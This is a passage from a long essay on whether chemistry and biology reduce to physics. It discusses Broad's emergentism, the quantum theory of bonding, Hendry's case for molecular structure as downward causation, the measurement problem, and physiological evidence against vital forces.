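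The approximations also have to be very good, because many chemical properties depend on small differences between large energies. Separating a mole of silver chloride (143 grams) into ions takes roughly 915 kilojoules, and the ions release roughly 850 when water surrounds them. The compound barely dissolves mainly because of that difference of about 65 kilojoules. An error of 1 per cent in the first figure would make the calculated solubility wrong by a factor of about six. Measuring the solubility is much easier, so for practical purposes Broad's advice to study a sample of silver chloride is still good.

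Dirac could not have checked his claim about the whole of chemistry in 1929, when physicists had done calculations for little more than hydrogen and helium. The claim has since gained support because the errors shrink as the approximations improve, as they did for hydrogen. If the calculations people could finish had kept coming out wrong, there would be little reason to accept that the rest of chemistry is deducible in principle.

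Dirac also wrongly thought that relativity was unimportant for ordinary chemistry. The innermost electrons of silver move at about a third of the speed of light and those of gold at more than half, which is why gold is yellow. But the correction comes from an equation for the electron that Dirac had published in 1928. That equation applies to all electrons, so chemists don't need a special law for silver or gold.

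### Scerri's objections

Eric Scerri, a historian and philosopher of chemistry, thinks that McLaughlin gives quantum mechanics too much credit. He argues that chemists already had a workable theory of bonding in Lewis's 1916 proposal of the shared electron pair, and that the quantum theory continued Lewis's theory rather than overthrowing it. In 1928, Pauling likewise presented his own account as equivalent to Lewis's in simple cases.

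Both points are right, and the first is awkward for Broad, who wrote in 1925 that chemists who accepted the electron theory could make "scarcely any use of it" in their investigations. But Lewis's theory could not have supplied step 2 of McLaughlin's argument, because it left open what holds the shared pair in place. Lewis suggested in 1916 that electrical forces might stop obeying the inverse-square law at very short distances. An emergentist could have accepted all his diagrams and still believed in chemical forces. Quantum theory kept the shared pair and made it possible to calculate the bond's strength from ordinary electrical forces, and McLaughlin's argument depends on that calculation.

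Scerri's next objection is that quantum mechanics does not by itself predict which compounds form. Acetone and propionaldehyde, Broad's own example, consist of the same atoms in different arrangements. Scerri points out in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* that compounds with the same formula and different structures have identical Hamiltonians. A chemist therefore can't tell from the Hamiltonian alone which of the two is in the flask.

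A partial reply is that the same Hamiltonian gives an energy for each fixed arrangement of the nuclei, and acetone's comes out about 0.3 eV lower than propionaldehyde's. Propionaldehyde doesn't simply turn into acetone, because its atoms would have to pass through arrangements with much higher energies, which theorists can also calculate. The theory doesn't determine which compound somebody made, but mechanics doesn't determine whether somebody has wound a clock either, and we don't call clocks emergent for that reason.

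The reply is only partial because the theorist puts in the arrangement of the nuclei by hand. Robin Hendry bases his case for downward causation on this step. Seifert (2022) reports in *Open questions on emergence in chemistry* that philosophers who defend strong emergence in chemistry now do so mainly for molecular structure.

Scerri's last objection is that many calculations rely on data from chemistry. By his strict standard, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reducing chemistry to quantum mechanics requires calculating the properties of atoms and molecules "entirely from first principles, without recourse to any experimental input whatsoever". Much of quantum chemistry does not meet this standard. In 1993, for example, Axel Becke set three numbers in a formula by fitting it to measured energies of atoms and small molecules, and a version of his formula became one of the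 most widely used methods in the field.

Such a method fails Scerri's test, but its successes still count against Broad. Becke fitted his formula to some compounds, and chemists then used it to predict others, which would be impossible if each compound had its own ultimate law. Those successes are much weaker evidence for step 2, because if a chemical force existed, fitting could absorb some of its effect into the three numbers without anyone noticing. The case against chemical forces therefore has to rest on calculations without fitted numbers.

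Hydrogen passes that test, and for molecules of a few light atoms the best such calculations come within about 0.04 eV of experiment, around 1 per cent of a typical bond. A chemical force that contributed much to the bonding in these molecules would have shown up. But these calculations can't detect a force that appears only when hundreds of atoms are arranged in a particular way. The evidence against such a force is more general. Earley writes in *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry* that by about the middle of the twentieth century physicists had established that all the interactions they studied involved only gravity, electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. That is a good reason to expect no other forces in large molecules, though it doesn't come from measuring those molecules.

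### Entangled electrons as an emergent whole

Other philosophers have argued that quantum mechanics itself contains emergence, and they have a point. The spins of the bonding pair in ψ₊ are opposite whichever direction physicists measure them along. In one of the three spin states that go with ψ₋, the spins are opposite when measured along the vertical but the same when measured along a horizontal direction. Complete descriptions of each spin on its own are identical in the two states, so a physicist could not use them to predict whether the atoms will bond.

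Paul Humphreys argued in 1997 that some properties fuse when things interact, and gave entangled quantum states as an example. On his account the original properties no longer exist, and the fused one has effects of its own. This would answer Kim's exclusion argument, because a property that no longer exists can't be a rival cause. Frederick Kronz and Justin Tiehen took up the idea in 2002, but held that the parts survive and that nobody can characterise them independently of the whole. Their version fits a molecule better, because a hydrogen molecule still contains two electrons, each with its mass and charge, and the Hamiltonian has terms for both.

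Entanglement refutes the mechanist assumption that a physicist can always describe the parts of a system separately and then combine the descriptions, but it doesn't rescue the British emergentists' claim about compounds. Physicists learned the rule for joint wavefunctions from another whole, the helium atom, which Broad's definition allows. Together with the Hamiltonian, that rule lets them deduce the entangled state that two hydrogen atoms will settle into. The entangled state adds no force to the Hamiltonian.

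Entanglement also doesn't mark where chemistry begins. Physicists have sent entangled pairs of photons many kilometres apart. If "emergent" means only that the states of the parts don't fix the state of the whole, then entangled electrons are emergent, but so are many physical systems that have nothing to do with compounds.

### What chemistry keeps

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which chemistry might reduce to physics. Ontological reduction means that more fundamental properties determine chemical ones, and epistemological reduction means that the laws of chemistry follow from the laws of physics. Broad already accepted something close to the first, and the emergentism he described added only that each compound had its own determining laws. The quantum theory of the bond makes that addition very hard to believe, because one set of laws for electrons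 and nuclei gives the right answer wherever anyone has been able to calculate accurately enough to check.

The epistemological sense is more demanding. To derive the laws of chemistry from physics, one has to connect the vocabularies of the two sciences, and words such as "acid" and "bond" do not appear in the Hamiltonian. A chemist must know what an acid is before anyone can look for one among the solutions of Schrödinger's equation. Philosophers also disagree about where the boundary between chemistry and physics lies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some count quantum chemistry as chemistry and others as physics.

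Chemical explanations can also be better than physical ones for some purposes. Vinegar and lemon juice are both acidic because their molecules contain the grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen that Broad mentioned. The enormous wavefunctions of the two kinds of molecule would contain this information, but they would make it hard to see what the molecules have in common.

Broad observed that, whatever the ultimate truth, chemists and physiologists are forced in practice "to behave as if" the things they study had emergent properties. Chemists still explain acidity by groups of atoms and measure the solubility of silver chloride. Neither requires believing in chemical forces, so McLaughlin's argument gives them no reason to stop.

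## Does molecular structure bring downward causation back?

Quantum chemists normally decide where a molecule's nuclei are before they calculate what it does. Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry at Durham, thinks this step may hide a real influence of the whole molecule on its parts. If it does, chemistry contains downward causation even without any chemical force.

### Two compounds, one Hamiltonian

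Ethanol and dimethyl ether are isomers. Each molecule has two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, but the oxygen sits between a carbon and a hydrogen in ethanol and between the two carbons in dimethyl ether. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C.

The complete Hamiltonian of ethanol has a kinetic term for each of its 9 nuclei and 26 electrons, and an electrical term for each of the 595 pairs they form. Dimethyl ether has the same nuclei and electrons, so its complete Hamiltonian is the same. To calculate a structure, theorists usually apply the Born-Oppenheimer approximation, which lets them fix the nuclei in chosen positions. They find one energy minimum at the arrangement chemists have found in ethanol and another at the ether's arrangement.

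Hendry, in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry*, accepts that this explains the shape of each molecule "after a fashion". But the theorist began with one equation for both compounds and ended with a different equation for each only because she put in the arrangements by hand. Hendry argues that the complete equation allows both compounds and doesn't determine which of them arises. *Reduction, Emergence and Physicalism* mentions two members of a larger set of isomers, cubane, whose carbon atoms form a cube, and vinylbenzene, the raw material of polystyrene. Both have eight carbons, eight hydrogens and 56 electrons. Hendry allows that each isomer may correspond to its own set of solutions to the one equation, but says that nobody has worked this out in detail.

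Hendry calls the complete Hamiltonian "resultant" and the one with a structure written in "configurational". In the hydrogen molecule, the resultant Hamiltonian has the eight terms that Heitler and London used, plus two for the kinetic energy of the protons, and the distance R between the protons is a variable. The configurational Hamiltonian drops those two terms and fixes R at a number, such as 1.40 bohr, without changing any force. *Is chemistry supervenient on physics?* (2015), a blog post on Hendry's work, instead describes the configurational Hamiltonian as one that scientists have adjusted to fit observed energies. Such an adjustment could conceal a new force, like the one that W produced in the imaginary triangle, so it matters which kind a chemist is using. Scerri complains that Hendry never identifies any configurational Hamiltonians for his own examples.

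### The molecule with no direction

Hendry's second problem concerns symmetry. In hydrogen chloride, the electrons gather towards the chlorine, which makes the molecule a dipole. But the strength of the electrical force between two particles depends only on the distance between them and is the same in every direction. The lowest exact state of an isolated hydrogen chloride molecule is therefore spherically symmetric, and its average dipole is zero. The higher rotational states aren't spherical, but their average dipole is also zero. The asymmetry enters the calculation when the theorist fixes the positions of the nuclei.

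In *Chemistry* (2008), Hendry attacks the "proxy defense", the claim that a calculation with fixed nuclei merely stands in for an exact one that is too hard to do. He says that fixing the nuclei barely changes the energy but completely changes the symmetry, and that chemists rely on asymmetry to explain how molecules behave. The physicist R. G. Woolley, whose work Hendry draws on, has pressed this point since the 1970s. On their view, a bigger computer wouldn't help, because the exact equation for an isolated molecule doesn't contain the structure.

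For hydrogen chloride the problem is less serious than it looks, because the spherical state has a bond length and an uneven distribution of charge, though it has no orientation. Every direction from the chlorine to the hydrogen is equally probable, but the nuclei are about 0.127 nanometres apart, typically to within 6 per cent. Whichever way the hydrogen lies, the electrons are denser on the chlorine's side.

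Spectroscopists measure the dipole by applying an electric field, and the exact treatment predicts the result. A field of a million volts per metre mixes a little of the next rotational state into the lowest one, and the average dipole along the field rises from zero to about 0.6 per cent of its full value. A theorist can calculate the full dipole from that response without fixing the nuclei. This is one of two routes that Hendry leaves open in *Chemistry*, where he says that structure might come from a molecule's interactions with its environment or from a force besides the electrical one. He thinks the first would make structure an "oddly relational" feature of a molecule.

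Mirror-image molecules are a harder case. A carbon atom with four different groups attached can hold them in two arrangements, related like left and right hands. The distances between nuclei are the same in both, but the two arrangements turn the plane of polarised light in opposite directions. In 1849 Louis Pasteur sorted the left- and right-handed crystals of a salt of tartaric acid by hand, dissolved them separately, and found that each solution still turned the light its own way. The difference therefore lay in the dissolved particles, not in how they had stacked in the crystal. Theorists can calculate the observed angles if they fix the nuclei in one arrangement. But in the exact lowest-energy state of an isolated molecule, the two arrangements have equal weight and the angle is zero.

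### Constraint without force

Hendry takes from Broad the idea that emergentists make a counternomic claim, which is a claim about what would happen if the laws were different. They claim that the parts of an emergent whole sometimes behave differently from how they would if the world worked as the reductionist imagines. For molecules, the reductionist imagines electrons and nuclei that obey only the resultant Hamiltonian. So there is downward causation in a molecule if its particles behave differently from how that Hamiltonian alone would make them behave. In *Chemistry and the completeness of physics* (2003), Hendry applied this test to the Hamiltonians that spectroscopists use and argued that they fit Broad's picture better than the physicalist's.

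In the triangle of repelling particles, the laws for pairs gave a force of 1.73 but the measured force was 2.10, so the laws for simple systems were wrong there. Hendry's emergentist does not expect such a discrepancy. Hendry thinks that the more basic laws hold everywhere but sometimes fail to determine what happens, and that the molecule's structure supplies "the missing determination". He compares quantum mechanics to thermodynamics, whose laws apply to every system but have to be combined with other information about it.

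When two billiard balls collide, the conservation laws hold but don't settle the outcome. There are four unknown quantities after the collision, a north-south and an east-west speed for each ball. Conservation of energy and momentum supplies only three equations, so one quantity is left open. The point where the balls touched settles it. But a physicist who asks why the point of contact matters finds another law, for the force between the surfaces. An emergentist about molecules has to hold that there is no deeper law of this kind. Hendry accepts this in *Chemistry*, and describes emergentism as the view that each structure has its own law, which is not an instance of any deeper physical law. This is Broad's "unique and ultimate" law of silver chloride, restated in the language of quantum mechanics.

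Hendry admits that the view conflicts with causal closure. He replaces closure with a weaker principle he calls the ubiquity of physics, on which physical laws apply to everything and are never broken, but needn't fix every physical effect. Kim's exclusion argument needs closure and would not work with ubiquity alone. Hendry says that philosophers hardly ever argue for closure, and names McLaughlin and David Papineau as exceptions. He adds that if physics determines everything, chemistry is where one would most expect to see it, but the evidence there fits both views equally well.

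Hendry also argues from liquid water, without relying on the Hamiltonian. Pure water conducts electricity because a few of its molecules split into charged ions, and the extra charge passes along chains of molecules without any matter travelling with it. (The share is about two in a billion. Hendry's figure of one in ten million is the concentration in moles per litre.) No collection of intact, neutral molecules has this power. A reductionist replies that the power comes from the molecules and their interactions, and Hendry asks what justifies crediting the molecules in advance with whatever their interactions turn out to produce. By Broad's definition, the conductivity is emergent if and only if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from how a few water molecules interact, so the question shouldn't be decided in advance.

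Hendry says the evidence supports the emergentist reading at least as well as it supports reduction, but he says he isn't committed to the emergentist reading.

### Is anything left undetermined?

The isomer argument depends on what we should expect of a complete theory. Hendry's model is Newtonian astronomy, in which the laws fix every future position of the planets in the solar system "given only its current state". Even by that standard, we shouldn't expect the Hamiltonian alone to determine which compound is in a flask, just as we can't tell from the laws of mechanics alone whether somebody has wound a clock. Given a molecule's present wavefunction, Schrödinger's equation does fix how that wavefunction changes.

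Hendry's first problem remains because the starting state doesn't determine which product forms. When the starting materials can form two products, Schrödinger's equation leads to a superposition, a single wavefunction with one part for each product. Yet chemists always find molecules of one product and molecules of the other in the flask, never a superposition.

In *Top-down causation regarding the chemistry–physics interface* (2011), Scerri sides with neither McLaughlin nor Hendry. He thinks the gap is in the theory rather than in nature, and he compares molecular structure to the fixed orbits of Bohr's atom. Bohr had to assume the orbits, but in 1926 Schrödinger's equation made it possible to derive the energies he had calculated from them. Structure might become derivable in the same way. The comparison shows that something physicists had to assume can later turn out to follow from a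 better theory, but it gives no reason to expect that this will happen with structure.

He proposes that a newly formed C₂H₆O molecule really has no structure, and gets one almost at once through decoherence. When a molecule from the air bounces off it, the air molecule rebounds differently from ethanol than from ether. The ethanol and ether parts of the superposition then become linked to different states of the surroundings, and neither has any noticeable effect on the other from then on. According to Scerri, theorists can compute how long this takes, and for molecules it is typically some femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second).

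### Structure and the measurement problem

Decoherence explains why the two parts stop affecting each other, but it doesn't remove either part, so it can't by itself explain why a chemist finds one compound and not the other. The same difficulty arises in any quantum measurement, and Franklin and Seifert argue in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem* that Hendry's problems are only instances of it.

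They use a formulation by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in which three statements all look true:

1. The wavefunction describes a system completely.
2. The wavefunction always changes according to Schrödinger's equation, or something like it.
3. Measurements have single, definite outcomes.

The three statements cannot all be true. Suppose a molecule is in a superposition of left- and right-handed forms, and a chemist measures which way it turns polarised light. The second statement implies that her instrument ends up in a superposition of the two readings, and the first implies that nothing further about the instrument could make it show just one. Yet she sees only one reading. Hendry's claim that the exact state has no handedness relies on the first two statements, and his claim that real molecules are left- or right-handed relies on the third. Franklin and Seifert conclude that any solution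 to the measurement problem will also solve Hendry's problem.

The mirror-image case is called Hund's paradox, after Friedrich Hund, who described it in 1927. The states of definite energy are the sum and the difference of the left- and right-handed wavefunctions, so a molecule that starts out left-handed slowly turns into its mirror image and back. Hund's answer was that for most molecules this takes too long for anyone to see. This explains why a left-handed molecule stays left-handed, but not how it became left-handed. In living things, sugars are one-handed because the machinery that makes them is one-handed, but an ordinary laboratory synthesis gives equal amounts of both forms.

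Franklin and Seifert work through three solutions to the measurement problem, each of which gives up one of Maudlin's statements:

| Solution | What it gives up | An isolated molecule | Why chemists find one structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many worlds (Everett) | single outcomes | usually has no definite structure | decoherence separates the parts of the superposition into worlds, each with its own structure |
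| Pilot wave (de Broglie and Bohm) | the completeness of the wavefunction | its particles always have positions, but often not in the arrangement chemists draw | the particles' starting positions settle which part of the wave they follow |
| Spontaneous collapse | Schrödinger's equation without exceptions | usually has no definite structure | a random collapse picks one part once something large becomes involved |

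None of the three requires structure to act on the parts from above. Franklin and Seifert argue that an isolated molecule generally doesn't have the structure that chemists draw, so quantum mechanics isn't failing to capture it. They add that nobody can settle whether structure reduces to physics without first choosing a solution to the measurement problem. They don't claim to have shown that chemistry reduces, and they leave open, for instance, how chemists justify the particular assumptions they make when they treat the nuclei as fixed.

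They treat the lowest state of the complete Hamiltonian as a superposition of all the isomers, which suits mirror images better than other isomers. Mirror images have the same energy under the electrical force alone, so they get equal shares. Dimethyl ether lies about half an electronvolt above ethanol, so the lowest state is ethanol with a negligible share of ether. A superposition of the two compounds would have to come from the reaction that made them.

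Hendry has objected that it is unclear what a superposition of two isomers would physically be, and that Franklin and Seifert don't explain how to prepare one. Ammonia, a very light molecule, can be prepared in a superposition of two arrangements of its atoms. The molecule is a flat pyramid with nitrogen at the top, and the nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens. A molecule that starts the right way up is upside down about 20 trillionths of a second later. The two states of definite energy are superpositions of the upright and inverted pyramids, and the first maser, in 1954, worked by separating molecules in one of these states from molecules in the other. Preparing a superposition of ethanol and ether would be far more difficult, since bonds would have to break and re-form.

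Hendry could appeal to collapse theories, because their laws give only probabilities and something else could settle each outcome. But in the version that Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in 1986, the behaviour of a visible speck of matter is a resultant, because it follows from a law for single particles and multiplication. Each particle collapses about once in 300 million years. An ethanol molecule, with 72 protons, neutrons and electrons, would wait more than four million years on average, while a visible speck has so many particles that it collapses almost at once.

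An emergentist could still say that the structure settles which outcome each collapse has. Suppose the particle laws predict that a reaction will give left- and right-handed molecules with equal probability. If structure influences the result and the products still come out half and half, no measurement can distinguish this influence from chance. If they come out sixty to forty, and nothing one-handed in the flask explains it, the particle laws have given the wrong probabilities and so failed outright, which is more than Hendry's emergentist wants to claim. Many-worlds and pilot-wave theories leave even less room for such an influence, because their laws fix everything once the starting state is given.

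### Calculations that leave the nuclei free

Theorists have derived shapes from the exact equation for a few very small systems, even though the symmetry problem seems to rule this out. They treat both nuclei and electrons as moving particles and look for structure in the resulting wavefunction. For hydrogen, this gives an average distance between the protons of about 1.45 bohr. The energy minimum is at 1.40, and the average is a little larger because the protons vibrate and stretching the bond takes less energy than squeezing it by the same amount.

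In *On the emergence of molecular structure* (2011), Edit Mátyus, Jürg Hutter, Ulrich Müller-Herold and Markus Reiher studied systems of three charged particles, two of them alike and the third with the opposite charge. Two electrons and a proton make a negative hydrogen ion, which is a hydrogen atom with an extra electron. Two protons and an electron make the hydrogen molecule ion. The Hamiltonian has the same form in both, and only the masses differ. The calculation gives the probability of finding one of the like particles at each distance from the centre of mass. In the atomic case, this probability is highest at the centre. In the molecular case, it is low at the centre and higher in a surrounding shell, as expected for two nuclei that stay apart while the line between them has no preferred direction. Varying the masses changes one pattern into the other, without any structure being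 put in. Positronium with an extra electron, which has two electrons and a positron of the same mass, shows the molecular pattern.

In *Quantum Definition of Molecular Structure* (2024), Lucas Lang, Henrique Cezar, Ludwik Adamowicz and Thomas Pedersen proposed that having a structure means that the positions of the nuclei are strongly correlated, so that knowing where two of them are lets you infer a good deal about where the others are. They tested this on an ion of three heavy-hydrogen nuclei and two electrons. They randomly sampled many sets of nuclear positions from the exact kind of wavefunction, in proportion to their probabilities, and used a machine-learning method to look for patterns in the sample. It found an equilateral triangle, the shape chemists already assigned to the ion.

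In 2002, Mauricio Cafiero and Adamowicz calculated the dipole of lithium hydride, a lopsided molecule, with the nuclei free to move. They applied a weak electric field and found how the energy responded, and their result agreed closely with experiment. The symmetry argument about hydrogen chloride might lead one to think this calculation impossible.

These results count against Hendry's claim that structure isn't in the exact equation. They don't resolve the isomer problem, since none of these systems has isomers or a handedness. Brian Sutcliffe and Woolley still hold that the exact solutions for isolated molecules provide no basis for a quantum theory of chemistry, and that some new idea is needed. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a structure. *Reframing the Reduction Emergence Debate around Chemistry* compares a relational account of structure with a dispositional one, and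 argues that the case for or against reduction differs between them. An isolated molecule in a spherical state can have a structure if that means a disposition to show a certain arrangement when something interacts with the molecule, but not if it means nuclei at definite places.

### What would settle it

A calculation could settle the part of the dispute that concerns what the Hamiltonian contains. Hydrogen cyanide and hydrogen isocyanide are about the simplest isomers, with three nuclei and fourteen electrons. The hydrogen is attached to the carbon in hydrogen cyanide and to the nitrogen in hydrogen isocyanide, which is higher in energy by about 0.6 electronvolts. If a calculation with free nuclei gave one family of states with the hydrogen near the carbon and another, at the right higher energy, with it near the nitrogen, it would show in detail that isomers correspond to different solutions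 of one equation, which Hendry says nobody has shown. If accurate calculations kept missing the second family, that would be a serious result in his favour.

The rest needs experiments on cold, isolated molecules, such as one that should switch between its left- and right-handed forms in a second or so according to the resultant Hamiltonian. If it oscillates at the predicted rate, its structure isn't holding the nuclei to one arrangement, and the particles are behaving as the laws for particles imply. If it stayed left-handed, experimenters would first have to rule out stray collisions, light and the weak nuclear force. The weak force gives the two forms very slightly different energies and can by itself hold a molecule in one of them if the oscillation is slow enough. Experimenters could then test what the effect depends on. If it grew with the number of particles, whatever their arrangement,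 it would support a collapse theory. If it differed between two isomers with the same particles in a way that no one could calculate from those particles, it would be the first measured case of the downward causation that Hendry describes.

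## What happened to the claim about living things?

Nobody can solve Schrödinger's equation for a living organism, so the success of quantum chemistry doesn't by itself refute what the emergentists said about living things. The relevant evidence came mainly from physiologists and biochemists. Much of it counts against added agents such as Driesch's entelechy, which Broad also rejected. It is harder to say whether it counts against Broad's Emergent Vitalism, the view that ordinary chemicals, once arranged as a living body, behave in ways nobody could deduce from their behaviour elsewhere.

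### Driesch's half embryos

Driesch expected to confirm Roux's result. In 1891 he took sea urchin eggs that had just divided into two cells and shook them in a small tube of seawater for several minutes, until some of the pairs separated. At first an isolated cell divided as if its partner were still there, and produced half of the usual ball of cells, open on one side. By the next morning the opening had closed, forming a complete hollow ball of half the normal size. Some of these grew into small larvae of the normal shape. He later got whole larvae from cells that he separated at the four-cell stage. He also squeezed eggs between glass plates, which pushed their nuclei into unusual positions, and the eggs still developed normally after he released them.

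Driesch inferred that what an early cell becomes depends on its position in the whole embryo, and that each cell could have become any part. He argued that no machine could work this way, because a machine that builds an embryo would need different parts in a definite spatial arrangement. Cutting such a machine in two would leave neither half complete, yet half of a sea urchin embryo builds a whole larva. He concluded that something other than a spatial arrangement of parts directs development.

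Broad replied that the smallest fragment anyone can cut from an organism may still contain an enormous number of similar, very complex microscopic structures. Similarly, dividing a sack of watches into two sacks leaves working watches in both. A sea urchin egg is about a tenth of a millimetre across and contains more than 10¹⁶ molecules, so half an egg has plenty of room for such structures. Broad added that even if Driesch had refuted mechanism, he would have given no reason to prefer an entelechy to emergence.

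Later biology supports Broad's first point. Nearly every cell of an embryo contains a complete copy of its DNA. The first two divisions of a sea urchin egg run from pole to pole, so each of the first four cells gets a share of every layer of the egg's contents. The third division separates top from bottom, and the top half on its own usually forms only a hollow ball without a gut. Broad's answer doesn't explain why two cells that could each form a larva produce only one when they stay together. To form a single larva, the cells have to influence each other, and biologists have since identified many of the molecules involved.

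### Measuring an animal's energy

If a vital force created energy or used it up, the energy an animal gives off would not match the energy in its food. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace put a guinea pig in a vessel surrounded by ice and compared how much ice its heat melted with how much carbon dioxide it breathed out. Lavoisier concluded that respiration is a form of combustion. Spurrett (1999), in *The Completeness of Physics*, follows this research through the next century to the German physiologist Max Rubner, who made the decisive measurements between 1889 and 1894.

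Rubner kept dogs in a chamber that measured both their heat and the gases they exchanged. He calculated how much heat a dog should give off, based on the food and body tissue it used up, and compared this with the heat the chamber measured. Over 45 days the two totals differed by less than half a per cent, although single runs were off by as much as 3 per cent. He concluded that food is the only source of an animal's heat.

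Around 1900 Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict did the same with people at Wesleyan University in Connecticut. A volunteer lived for several days in a sealed, copper-lined chamber the size of a large cupboard, which in some experiments contained a stationary bicycle. Water flowing through pipes carried away his heat, and the experimenters measured how much the water warmed. They checked the apparatus by burning a known quantity of alcohol inside it. On average, the energy the volunteers gave off matched the energy they took in to within about 0.2 per cent.

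That is very good agreement for an experiment on a living person, but it does not rule out a small vital force. A 70-kilogram man at rest uses about 2,300 kilocalories a day, and 0.2 per cent of that is enough energy to lift him 28 metres. A force that only steered molecules inside his nerves would need far less.

### Why energy conservation is not enough

Even a perfect energy balance would not rule out a vital force, because, as Bain saw, such a force could have its own potential energy. Suppose that 10 kilocalories of chemical energy are converted into this potential energy while a man sleeps, and then into movement when he cycles the next day. Over 24 hours the calorimeter shows a perfect balance, although a vital force has been acting the whole time. Nineteenth-century physiologists meant something like this by "nervous energy", the potential energy of a special nervous force.

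A vital force might also do no work. A magnetic field, for example, pushes a moving charge at right angles to its motion, which changes the charge's direction but not its energy. According to Leibniz, whom Spurrett quotes, Descartes thought the soul could redirect the body's matter in a similar way. Leibniz replied that the total direction of motion in matter is also conserved. In modern terms, momentum is conserved, so a vital force that pushes one molecule to the left must push something else to the right, as the configurational force in the imaginary triangle of particles did.

 

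Spurrett accepts that conservation alone threatens only the silliest emergentist positions. He gives more weight to the physiologists' success in accounting for energy of known types. They learned the fixed rates at which heat, movement, electricity and chemical energy convert into one another, and each conversion they understood left less for a vital force to do. This counts against a vital force only if somebody has traced the conversions inside the body, because a calorimeter compares only what goes in with what comes out. *Causal closure principles and emergentism* is blunter, calling the arguments from conservation laws discredited, and *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* also rejects the attempt to deduce causal closure from those laws.

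### Taking the cell apart

Biochemists traced the conversions by breaking cells apart and studying what the parts could do. Pasteur had concluded that fermentation needs living yeast. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand, squeezed out the juice in a hydraulic press and added sugar as a preservative. The juice turned the sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide without any living cells. It worked far more slowly than live yeast, so a vitalist could still say that something was missing. In the following decade Arthur Harden and William Young found that adding phosphate and a small molecule from boiled yeast juice greatly sped up the reaction, which showed that what had been missing was chemical.

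Buchner's result also bears on Broad's version of vitalism, because Broad's definition lets a mechanist learn from simpler wholes, and yeast juice is a simpler whole than a yeast cell. But the result concerned only fermentation. Broad suggested the power of reproduction as a property that nobody could deduce, and in 1925 nobody knew how reproduction worked at the level of molecules.

James Watson and Francis Crick made the first large step in 1953 with their model of DNA. It has two strands, and each of the four chemical units on one strand pairs with only one kind of unit on the other, through weak electrical attractions between atoms. Each strand can therefore serve as a template for a new partner. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei took an artificial strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, made of one repeated unit, and added it to an extract of broken bacteria. The extract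 produced a protein-like chain of a single repeated amino acid. This was the first entry in the genetic code, the rule that links the sequence of a gene to the sequence of a protein. In 1967 Arthur Kornberg and his colleagues used purified enzymes to copy the DNA of a virus, and the copies could infect bacteria.

Physicists have since measured the forces that single molecules exert. Kinesin is a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside cells. In 1993 Karel Svoboda, Steven Block and colleagues attached it to a microscopic bead, held the bead with a laser and watched the molecule advance in steps of 8 nanometres. Kinesin can pull with about 6 piconewtons, so one step does at most about 6 × 8 = 48 piconewton-nanometres of work. The fuel molecule it splits at each step provides about 80 piconewton-nanometres under the conditions in a cell. Kinesin also moves this way on a glass slide, outside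 the cell. A vital force that supplied much of the motion would have shown up in these measurements, which involve energies about 10²³ times smaller than the margin of error of Atwater's chamber.

### The argument from what nobody found

The philosopher David Papineau bases his case for causal closure on this record. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, quote his version of it, which comes to this:

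1. If special forces acted inside living bodies, they would make some particles move differently from how the familiar forces would move them.
2. Physiologists who looked in detail would probably have come across signs of this.
3. They have found signs only of the familiar forces.
4. So there are probably no special forces in living bodies, and causal closure holds there as it does elsewhere.

The evidence for step 3 is that when biologists have traced a movement in a cell far enough, they have found ordinary chemistry and electrical forces, and never a movement that those forces left unexplained. Step 3 doesn't mean that biologists can explain every movement in a cell. Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer objected in 2001 that the argument needs physiology to account for all bodily movements, which physiology plainly doesn't do. Montero and Papineau reply that the argument needs only the failure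 to find a special cause.

Spurrett draws the same conclusion but denies that his argument is essentially inductive. He says he is describing the state of science as a whole, in which vital forces have no place and nothing to do, rather than generalising from a list of failed ones. He thinks biology had been reduced to chemistry by the early twentieth century, and that Bohr's atom of 1913 then reduced chemistry to physics. Both dates are too early. Bohr's atom failed for helium and for the simplest molecule, and biologists in 1913 had no chemical account of heredity. Even today, the claim that vital forces have nothing to do rests on an induction, because it assumes that the movements nobody has traced are like those somebody has. *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* (2011), a summary of another of Papineau's essays, reports that he thinks the evidence became overwhelming only in the middle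 of the twentieth century. On that dating, Broad was not ignoring overwhelming evidence in 1925.

How much a failed search counts against something depends on how likely the search was to find it if it existed. Montero and Papineau point out that we reject ghosts partly because nobody has ever found one, but that someone who visits a cellar only by day can't conclude that it has no bats. Suppose a person starts out giving a vital force a probability of one half. If she thinks that research so far had a 90 per cent chance of revealing the force if it existed, the failure should lower her probability to 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If she thinks the chance was only 10 per cent, her probability should fall only to 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent.

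The first figure is, if anything, too low for a force strong enough to guide an embryo or drive a muscle. Such a force would have to move molecules against the familiar forces repeatedly, in cells that thousands of laboratories examine. The second figure may be fair for a force that arises only in an intact brain and slightly changes the timing of a few nerve cells' firing. Nobody can predict from chemistry when each cell in a living brain will fire, so nobody would notice such a small change.

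Configurational forces are especially hard to detect because they act only when the right arrangement is present. Biochemists who grind up cells destroy the arrangement, so they could miss such a force even if it existed. Montero and Papineau answer a similar worry by saying that no other kind of investigation has found special causes either. A more direct reply is that if the pieces do the same things in a test tube as in the cell, at much the same rate, the arrangement has nothing left to add. Checking this requires combining the measured behaviour of the pieces and comparing the result with a whole living cell.

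### Simulating a whole bacterium

In 1925 Broad wrote that nobody knew how to make a living body out of non-living materials. In July 2026 the University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* announced that Kate Adamala's team had built a cell that performs the basic functions of life. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) reports that it combines more lifelike properties than any earlier synthetic cell. Saey (2026), in *No, the ‘first synthetic life’ isn’t alive*, disputes that it is alive. An undisputed success would be a bigger problem for Driesch than for Broad. Chemists could make silver chloride from its elements, but Broad still thought that nobody could deduce its properties. His question about a cell is whether anyone can calculate what it will do.

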